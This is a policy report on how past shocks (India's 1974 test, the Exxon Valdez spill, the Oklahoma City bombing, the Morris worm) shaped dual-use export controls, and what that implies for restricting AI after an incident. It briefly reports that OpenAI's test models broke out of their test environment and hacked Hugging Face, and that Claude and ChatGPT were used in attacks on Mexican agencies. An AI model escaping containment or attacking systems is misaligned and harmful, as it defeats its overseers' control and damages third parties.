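# How dramatic incidents have shaped controls on dual-use technology, and what this implies for restricting AI after an incident

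## Dual-use technology and how export controls work

Dual-use technologies are goods, software or knowledge that have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Governments restrict trade in them mainly through export controls, which require official permission to send listed items abroad or share them with foreigners. Governments have often tightened these controls soon after a shock. New restrictions followed India's nuclear test in 1974, the 1987 news that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had sold forbidden machine tools to the Soviet Union, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Since 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). The older cases offer some evidence on how well further restrictions would work if a government wrote them in the weeks after an AI incident.

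### Dual use and AI incidents

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), defines an item as dual-use if it has both civilian applications and applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. An item can be a physical commodity, software or "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

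A precision milling machine that moves its cutting head along five axes at once can shape turbine blades for a power station or submarine propellers that run too quietly for an enemy to hear. A vaccine maker and a biological weapons program would want much the same fermenter, a sealed tank for growing microorganisms. Online retailers use AI chips, which perform very many multiplications in parallel, to recommend products, and a military could use them to design weapons or plan cyberattacks. An inspector who looked only at the machine, the tank or the chip could not tell which use the buyer had in mind, so export controls deal with the buyer as well as the object.

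*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, proposes defining an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls a danger that has not yet led to harm an "AI hazard". People debating policy usually use "incident" more loosely, to include near misses. This broader usage suits the study of government responses because officials also act on near misses. For example, a newly found way around a model's safeguards is only a hazard until somebody does damage with it, but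 it can be enough to lead officials to issue an order.

### One shipment of AI chips

The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The main law on dual-use exports lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its rules in force for the next 17 years by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced that arrangement and has no expiration date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the detailed rules under the Act, called the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department licenses weapons exports.

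An American company that wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud computing firm in Shanghai would start with the Commerce Control List. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives the list's ten categories, which run from nuclear items to propulsion systems. Each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Milling machines and fermenters are both in category 2, materials processing. The entries use measurable properties. For fermenters the main one is volume, and controls start at 20 liters. For chips it is "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800,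 well above the 4,800 at which the strictest part of the entry starts.

The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license, and exporting this chip to China requires one. Until January 2026, officials reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they refused a license unless the applicant had an exceptional case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

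The company applies through an online portal called SNAP-R. It must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that the total processing power of this product shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of the total it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

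The next check is on the end user. The seller must confirm that no military, military intelligence or weapons program will receive the chips or use them remotely. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers, and list every intended remote customer with a location or parent company in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies then decide whether to allow the sale, with the Defense Department in a leading role. Most of the information they receive comes from the buyer through the seller, and both want the sale to go ahead. The bureau has promised to confirm the certifications routinely, but a false customer list is much harder to detect from a distance than a mislabeled chip.

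A person who willfully violates export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In civil cases, the bureau can impose a penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If an H200 costs about $30,000, an unlicensed sale of 1,000 of them could bring a civil penalty of $60 million. The bureau can also bar a company from exporting at all. These penalties do not deter everyone. *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, by the data center contractor Introl, describes a smuggling case, unsealed in December 2025, involving $160 million of Nvidia chips.

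### Controls beyond the list

A list covers only what its writers foresaw, and a border check catches only what crosses a border. American law has several further devices.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Its *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that the export is considered to be to that person's country of nationality. A chip designer in California who shows controlled drawings to an Iranian colleague has therefore exported them to Iran under US law. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The definition also does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so the colleague may be free to run software whose source code he would need a license to read.

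Catch-all controls cover items that are not on the list. Under *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, exporters need a license for any item subject to the regulations if they know it will be used in certain nuclear activities. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so exporters can't avoid the requirement by not asking how an item will be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains that the regulations also cover purely civilian items, so catch-all controls can apply to a wide range of goods.

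An "is informed" letter is faster still. The bureau tells one company that a named product now needs a license for certain destinations or users. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and binds only that company. Nvidia received such a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before the bureau published a rule for the whole industry.

The US government can also issue general rules quickly. Most American agencies must publish a draft rule and take comments before issuing a final one, but the 2018 Act exempts export controls from this requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security often uses an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment.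 The US government therefore already has the legal means to act within days of an incident, at least where what it wants to restrict counts as an export.

### One country or many

A control by one country works only as long as buyers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Specialists call this the issue of foreign availability. In the 2018 Act, Congress described controls shared by several countries as the most effective kind, and controls by the United States alone on goods widely available abroad as generally less effective. The usual remedy is a supplier regime, in which the countries that make a technology agree on a common control list and each issues licenses under its own law.

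From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Cold War body, to keep common lists of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous, so one member could block another's sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Cold War export control body CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members, including Russia, exchange information and agree on lists of items to control, but each decides on its own exports and none can veto another's. All members must agree to add an item to the lists, so the arrangement responds slowly to a sudden event.

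### What a government can restrict in AI

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the chips and data centers that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total arithmetic operations, and American rules have used 10^26 operations to mark the largest runs. An H200 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of these chips three months. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run a copy of the model.

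A government can try to restrict the sale or remote use of chips, the transfer of model weights, access to a running model, or training runs on its own territory.

Controlling **the sale of chips** is the closest to traditional export control. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a few companies make the best ones. The main weakness of these controls is that chips can be diverted through third countries. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

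**Remote use of chips** long fell outside the rules. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in Malaysia without any item crossing a border. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule closes much of the gap by requiring a license to export chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200 chips, which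 would take roughly ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can still train smaller models below the limit, and they can apparently also rent chips at several unconnected sites.

**The transfer of weights** is harder to police, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a US control on weights in January 2025. The control covered little because, as the law firm King & Spalding noted, it exempted models whose developers publish the weights, along with unpublished models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule repealed it. The licensing terms for chips like the H200 still contain a narrower restriction, under which a buyer that rents out the chips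 must not pass weights trained on them to anyone the license application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

**Access to a running model** does not transfer the model itself. A user sends a question to a server and receives an answer. According to Wiley, the bureau held for years that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, provided that he could not download it and obtained no code, license key or controlled technology. The June 2026 order departed from that practice by suspending foreign nationals' access to two models of the American company Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

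**Domestic training runs** are mostly beyond the reach of export law. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, and keeps the weights there, has exported nothing. To restrict that training, a government needs a different kind of law, most likely one that requires developers whose runs exceed a compute threshold to report them, meet safety conditions or get permission. The US federal government has tried only reporting, the mildest of these. A 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

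## When a dramatic event changes policy and when it does not

The US government can restrict exports within days of an incident, but alarming events often lead to no new rules. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why only some events change policy, mostly by looking at disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. Their work helps explain what might follow an AI incident, but it cannot provide probabilities.

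### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 and applied it loosely to crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it more strictly, as a sudden and relatively rare event that harms a particular place or group of people, or reveals that such harm could come. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies get little head start in deciding how to present it. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

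This definition leaves out dangers that build up slowly. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, applied it to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not qualify because it had spread over months and experts had expected something like it, even though it dominated the news and the business of Congress. By the same reasoning, an AI-run attack that shut down a hospital network would be a potential focusing event, but a gradual loss of office jobs to AI would not. A near miss can qualify, since the definition includes harm that has not yet happened.

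Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and reported in a 1998 paper on natural disasters and industrial accidents that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The events could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. These effects varied greatly with the type of event and the groups already active in the field.

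Public attention to a dramatic event does not reliably change policy. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed airport security around the world. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention too, but they seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to how divided people are on the issue. Each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep out the other side's. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely makes new policy possible by itself, and that pressure more often builds as similar events accumulate.

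In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined what governments learn from such events. A disaster can expose the failings of existing policy and give officials a reason to revise it. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that a new law is weak evidence of learning, because many laws passed after disasters simply put more money into existing programs.

### From event to rule

Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal, and a political climate that favors action. A disaster supplies only the problem. Advocates may have worked on the proposal for years, waiting for a chance to get it adopted. That chance is usually brief, because public interest fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer.

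Getting from an event to a rule therefore takes roughly four steps. People have to notice the event and settle on an explanation for it, somebody must have a proposal that fits that explanation, and a body with the power to adopt the proposal has to agree. After the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, television showed dying seabirds for weeks. The public blamed a careless company and a tanker with a single hull. Congress already had draft bills because it had been arguing over oil spills for years. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls. The Coast Guard already had the authority and the inspectors to enforce such a rule.

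How people explain an incident's cause matters because it narrows the choice of remedy. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that experts saw major gaps in how OpenAI secured and monitored its models. Attributing the incident to those gaps favors rules on how developers run tests.

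Within a week, however, companies and safety advocates were arguing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though OpenAI's own closed models had carried out the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many observers feared open models would gain the same abilities within months and that users would remove their safeguards. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. Birkland describes this kind of effort to contain an issue. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) rejected the story of a rogue AI and argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Each of these accounts would lead to a different rule or to no rule at all.

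A proposal drafted before the event has a large advantage over one that officials must write afterward. A recent example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that its supporters had drafted before the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials also have more power to impose some measures than others. Unlike a limit on chip exports, a limit on training runs inside the United States would probably need a majority in Congress before attention moves elsewhere.

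### Two shocks that produced little control

On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh set off a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. Congress passed a broad anti-terrorism law a year later, but its only step on fertilizer was to order studies.

The Oklahoma City bombing drew intense national attention, so the obstacle to controlling ammonium nitrate came later in the policy process. Most people blamed McVeigh and the far-right militia movement rather than the fertilizer trade. Farmers used ammonium nitrate in huge quantities, and nobody had a cheap, proven additive that would make it useless to bombers. The remaining option was to check buyers, which would have burdened many legitimate ones.

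Congress did not regulate ammonium nitrate sales until December 2007, in a section of a spending bill. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers solid ammonium nitrate with at least 33% nitrogen by weight. It assigns the regulation of sales to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which did not exist in 1995. Officials first asked for comments in October 2008, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, published by CISA, the DHS agency that handles the program. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) then proposed a full rule, and in 2019 CISA sought comments on a technical study by Sandia National Laboratories. There was still no final rule in 2025, thirty years after the bombing, when DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it under "Long-Term Actions", a heading for rules that an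 agency does not expect to advance within a year.

The Morris worm did far less damage. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 machines. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the widely reported figure of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely and put the total cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a slightly altered version could have done so.

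Six days after the release, over 75 researchers and officials met to review the attack. The first recommendation in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) was for a coordination center where managers of computer sites could report problems and find solutions. The Defense Department's research agency created one within about a week. This Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) had five people at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. It could make recommendations but, as GAO noted, had no authority to enforce them.

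Stronger measures failed. GAO recommended an interagency group to set security policy for the whole Internet, but later recorded the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". House members introduced two bills against computer viruses, with criminal penalties and a right for victims to sue. By August 1990 the bills "may have died", wrote Stang (1990) in *NCSA Testimony on Virus Bills*, a letter from a computer security association to a House subcommittee. A jury had convicted Morris that January under a 1986 computer crime law, which probably weakened the case for a new one.

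Experts described the worm as a problem of weak passwords, slow repairs and having nobody to call. A response center gave people somewhere to call, cost little and needed no vote in Congress. No agency managed the Internet as a whole, so it was not obvious who would write a binding security rule.

Kingdon's account fits both cases in hindsight, but a historian can find some missing condition after any event that led to nothing. In a stricter test, researchers would rate the available proposals and political support soon after each event, before they know the outcome, and then check whether the ratings predicted it.

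### The selection problem

People who debate AI policy tend to cite events that governments acted on, such as India's 1974 nuclear test or the Toshiba affair. These cases can show how a control works after a government adopts it, but not how often a shock leads to one. Suppose ten dramatic events led to new export controls. A researcher who looks only at those ten cannot tell whether there were 12 dramatic events in total, most of which led to controls, or 200, of which 95% did not.

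Events that don't change policy are also hard to find later, because people stop writing about them. The 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives two recent AI examples. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT in attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, and the attacks received very little coverage. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker to automate its whole operation with AI. Most people working on AI policy missed the report.

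A better study would choose events by their own features. It might take every industrial accident in certain countries and decades that killed more than 20 people, and record how often the government adopted a binding restriction within five years. It would also need the rate for comparable periods without an accident, because governments sometimes regulate without one. Countries agreed on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, before any disaster in orbit. The difference between the two rates would estimate how much the accidents contributed.

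DeLeo and colleagues did a similar study of attention. They tested how well the number of cases in infectious disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 predicted stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*. Because the study covers a whole class of outbreaks, it includes minor ones that a historian might have skipped. But it measured only how much people talked about a disease, and the Oklahoma City and Morris cases stalled between talk and a binding rule.

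*When have warning shots led to international…*, an essay on AI governance, compares events that led to international agreements with events that did not. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest severity rating, but Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within months, while Fukushima led to a non-binding action plan. The essay concludes that agreements are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a capable institution and a solution are already available. It covers only well-documented cases that often come up in discussions of AI, so the comparison can suggest which conditions matter but not how often incidents lead to agreements.

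### Three tests of durability

A rule can also stay in force for decades with little effect. Judging whether a response to an event has lasted therefore requires checking whether it is still in force, whether officials still apply it, and whether it still has its intended effect.

Passing a control does not ensure that officials can apply it or that it will work as intended. The ammonium nitrate law is in force, but officials cannot apply it without a final rule. Officials did apply the American limits on selling AI chips to China, but the limits were less effective than intended while Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad.

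A response can also last without any legal force, so a researcher who looked only at statutes would miss it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. The institute later became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators.

The hardest of these questions is whether a rule still works, because answering it requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. Nobody has carried out a comparable fertilizer bombing in the United States since 1995. If the Department of Homeland Security had finished its rule in 2008, many people would now credit the rule for the absence of such attacks.

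### Will AI "warning shots" bring useful action?

In debates on AI, a "warning shot" is an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. Some people close to the industry think governments will need one before they act. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, says in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning in AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note to World* that the head of an AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Others expect smaller harms to be enough. In *AI risks are here*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Gill Whitehead of Oxford predicts that more incidents will bring more regulation if companies are slow to reduce the risks, and she points to society's low tolerance for harm to children.

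*Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter *The Real AI*, makes the most hopeful case. It argues that catastrophes such as Chernobyl are the wrong comparison because politicians could usually survive them, whereas an AI that escaped human control could kill everyone, including politicians. It concludes that politicians should treat the danger like a possible war once they understand it. On this view, less harmful events such as the Hugging Face intrusion already help, because the main obstacle is that people are not paying attention.

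The history of nuclear weapons supports the claim that governments can act on a danger they have never seen, because governments understood the bomb's power before anyone had detonated one. But the United States responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. This history therefore gives much less reason to expect restraint, especially when a rival might get the technology first.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that to bring an adequate response, an event must come early enough and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result. Most of the scenarios in the post fail on these last two conditions. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out, and the pandemic would give governments a reason to invest in AI for medicine. A cyberattack on a power grid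 would be easier to trace to AI, but the most likely reaction would be to buy AI for defense. The post concludes that possibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

"Adequate" here means a halt to the development of more powerful general AI. Someone who would be satisfied with reporting duties or better security at AI companies could accept most of this analysis and still expect useful results from an incident.

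The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting AI development. Its 2025 supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, uses COVID-19 as its main precedent. The pandemic may have started with a laboratory leak, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in most of the world. This is good evidence that enormous harm does not guarantee a sensible rule. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, though, so the case may mainly show what happens when nobody can establish the cause. The supplement also notes that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could likewise give a group the chance to push through a proposal it had already prepared, whether or not that proposal would have prevented the disaster.

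People also have to agree that a warning has occurred. A comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since little harm results, some people may see a warning where others see a minor bug. Elmore's post itself argues that a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean and can see what to do next. After the Hugging Face intrusion, even OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine*), but Klonick's objection shows that agreement on the phrase did not settle what the warning was about.

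The older cases support the pessimists' advice to prepare before an incident. Congress already had oil spill bills available in 1989, and the experts who met after the Morris worm wanted a center that an agency could set up without anyone else's approval. But preparation also helps opponents of new limits. In July 2026, the companies defending open-weight models published their letter three days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

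## Agreements among suppliers after India's 1974 nuclear test and Iraq's chemical attacks

If one government blocks a sale after an incident, a foreign competitor may simply make the sale instead. After India's nuclear test in 1974, and again after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the early 1980s, the main exporting countries tried to prevent this by agreeing on common rules. The groups they founded, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, still meet every year. The nuclear group first met within a year of India's test, but it took until 1992 to close gaps that its founders had known about from the start.

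### How a supplier regime works

Suppose seven countries make a part that a weapons program needs. If six refuse to sell it, the buyer buys it from the seventh, which earns the money the others gave up. Each country therefore has a reason to keep selling unless it expects the rest to stop. Stewart (2021), in *International Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, calls this a collective action problem and blames it for weaknesses in nuclear export controls.

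A supplier regime works best when few countries make the item, as with the most advanced AI chips today, because each additional supplier is another government to persuade and another possible source for the buyer. Members also need a common list precise enough that officials in different countries would stop the same goods, and a way to find out what other members have refused to sell.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), Reitmann explains that the group has two sets of guidelines. Part 1 covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor parts. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps and lasers. The guidelines are not legally binding.

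Members tell each other about the licenses they deny, partly through a secure online portal. If Germany refuses to sell a vacuum pump to a trading company in Dubai, and the company then approaches a Japanese manufacturer, Japanese officials can see the refusal and are supposed to consult Germany before they decide. Japan could still approve the sale. The group has no inspectors and does not decide collectively on individual exports, so the system depends on members wanting it to work.

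### India's test and the London meetings

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor and is separated out by a chemical process called reprocessing. India took this route, using a research reactor called CIRUS that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, notes that the reactor had no safeguards, which are international inspections and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material. This was partly because Canada had agreed to the deal before the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out these inspections. On May 18, 1974, India detonated what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive.

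The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and specialized equipment to countries without nuclear weapons, but it did not cover designs, know-how or dual-use goods. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters, had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods that members should export only under safeguards. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee.

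American officials had noticed this problem before the test. In an interagency report from March 1974, included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), they warned that other exporters might ignore the trigger list if they feared that France would undercut them. They proposed talks among suppliers about reprocessing and uranium enrichment. The test brought high-level attention to this idea, as the *Exxon Valdez* accident later did for oil spill bills that Congress already had ready.

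Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. French participation mattered most, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials did not want to join what looked like a cartel of nuclear "haves" or help create a nuclear version of CoCom. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later, eleven months after India's test.

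By November 1975 the suppliers had agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to accept safeguards on anything from the trigger list, protect the material physically and promise not to use its purchases for nuclear explosions. Suppliers would also exercise "restraint" in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology.

The suppliers could not agree on whether a buyer had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities or only on the ones it was importing. Canada, Britain and the United States preferred the broader condition, called full-scope safeguards. Without it, a country could run an inspected foreign reactor while also running a secret plant of its own. France rejected it because it amounted to imposing the treaty France had refused to sign. Since every member had a veto, the guidelines left out full-scope safeguards. They also left out dual-use goods, although the members knew that these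 could help a weapons program.

The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 on behalf of 15 governments. By then, press leaks had fed complaints about a secret cartel. In March, President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. The condition applied to the fuel that the United States supplied to India's Tarapur power station. India refused to open its other facilities to inspectors. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by letting France supply the fuel instead, so the United States lost a customer without changing Indian policy.

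### Pakistan's purchases during the dormant years

The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. France argued that further meetings would anger developing countries, and the Carter administration cared mainly about reprocessing, which it took up in a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

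Meanwhile, Pakistan had begun to build a bomb. It first planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which agreed to cancel the sale under American pressure. Pakistan then focused on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outward. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and started buying parts from firms that supplied Urenco.

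Most of these parts had other industrial uses and were not on the trigger list. For example, a centrifuge needs an inverter to supply high-frequency current, but factories also use inverters to run many kinds of motors, and elevators contain them too. A British official complained that officials had to choose between treating every such export as suspect, which would hurt British companies, and believing any buyer with a reasonable story.

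British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. Britain restricted its own exports in late 1978. There were no meetings at which to raise the matter with other governments, so it then approached them one by one. It started with the five countries that it thought made suitable inverters, then went to six more that might be able to make them. It did not approach a longer list of countries that included the Soviet Union and China. Pakistan already had working centrifuges by the time Britain made these approaches.

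Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on these goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, since several governments agreed to restrict the goods when Britain or the United States asked. But the members had never seriously discussed dual-use controls when they met, and the consensus rule would have let any of them refuse.

The cancelled French plant is better evidence that denying a technology can slow a program. Pakistan did not start its first reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. But it had enough enriched uranium for a bomb about a decade earlier, so the cancellation mainly pushed it to enrich uranium instead.

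### Iraq and the 1992 dual-use list

The revival began with a meeting in The Hague in March 1991, just after the Gulf War. According to Dedik and Thome, two officials at the US Department of Energy, 26 countries were following the guidelines by then.

The Hague meeting took place in March 1991, a month before the UN Security Council ordered the inspections that exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program. The program's discovery therefore cannot fully explain the agreement on dual-use controls, though historians usually credit it. The chair of the working group on these controls later denied that Iraq's actions had suddenly revealed the problem, but he gave the war much of the credit for the quick agreement. The inspectors' findings strengthened the case for controls by showing that Iraq, an NPT member whose declared facilities were under safeguards, had used imported dual-use goods in a program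 it hid from the IAEA.

The Cold War was also ending, and France announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, which removed its old objection to full-scope safeguards. The working group met four times in nine months. In April 1992, in Warsaw, the members adopted the dual-use guidelines and list and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports, with exceptions for reactor safety and existing contracts. They also set up annual meetings and a system for reporting license denials.

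It therefore took 17 years and a second shock to bring the 1975 guidelines close to what the Americans had wanted after India's test. Stewart argues that the group became a functioning regime only then. Anyone who studied only its first three years would have seen a quick success, with a published list and a growing membership, but Pakistan was buying what it needed during that time.

### The exemption for India

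In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose 1974 test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the decision by consensus, based on an American draft. The United States wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors.

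In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and allow IAEA inspections at the civilian ones. It also promised to follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Some members had doubts. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, told Scoop, a news site, that his country had pressed for the strongest possible safeguards before accepting the consensus.

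Critics say the exemption rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2013) concluded that it broke the link between the group's rules and the treaty. Supporters could reply that the exemption brought more Indian facilities under inspection than three decades of refusal had. But Reitmann notes that some nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities.

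The deal also offers some evidence of how the older restrictions had worked. By 2008 a uranium shortage had left Indian reactors running far below capacity, which made access to foreign fuel valuable to India. The restrictions had clearly harmed the country, but they had not stopped it from testing five more nuclear devices in 1998.

The 1992 exceptions had weakened the rule before 2008. Russia cited both to justify supplying fuel and equipment to India. China, which joined the group in 2004, claimed that an earlier agreement entitled it to sell reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the agreements Russia and China relied on contained no commitment to supply anything, but they could not block the sales.

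### Iraq's chemical attacks and the Australia Group

In March 1984, specialists sent to Iran by the UN secretary-general reported that bombs containing mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been dropped there. They did not name the attacker, but Iran was at war with Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for its chemical weapons from Western companies through ordinary trade. One ingredient, thiodiglycol, is used to make ink and dye textiles, but can be turned into mustard gas in a single chemical step.

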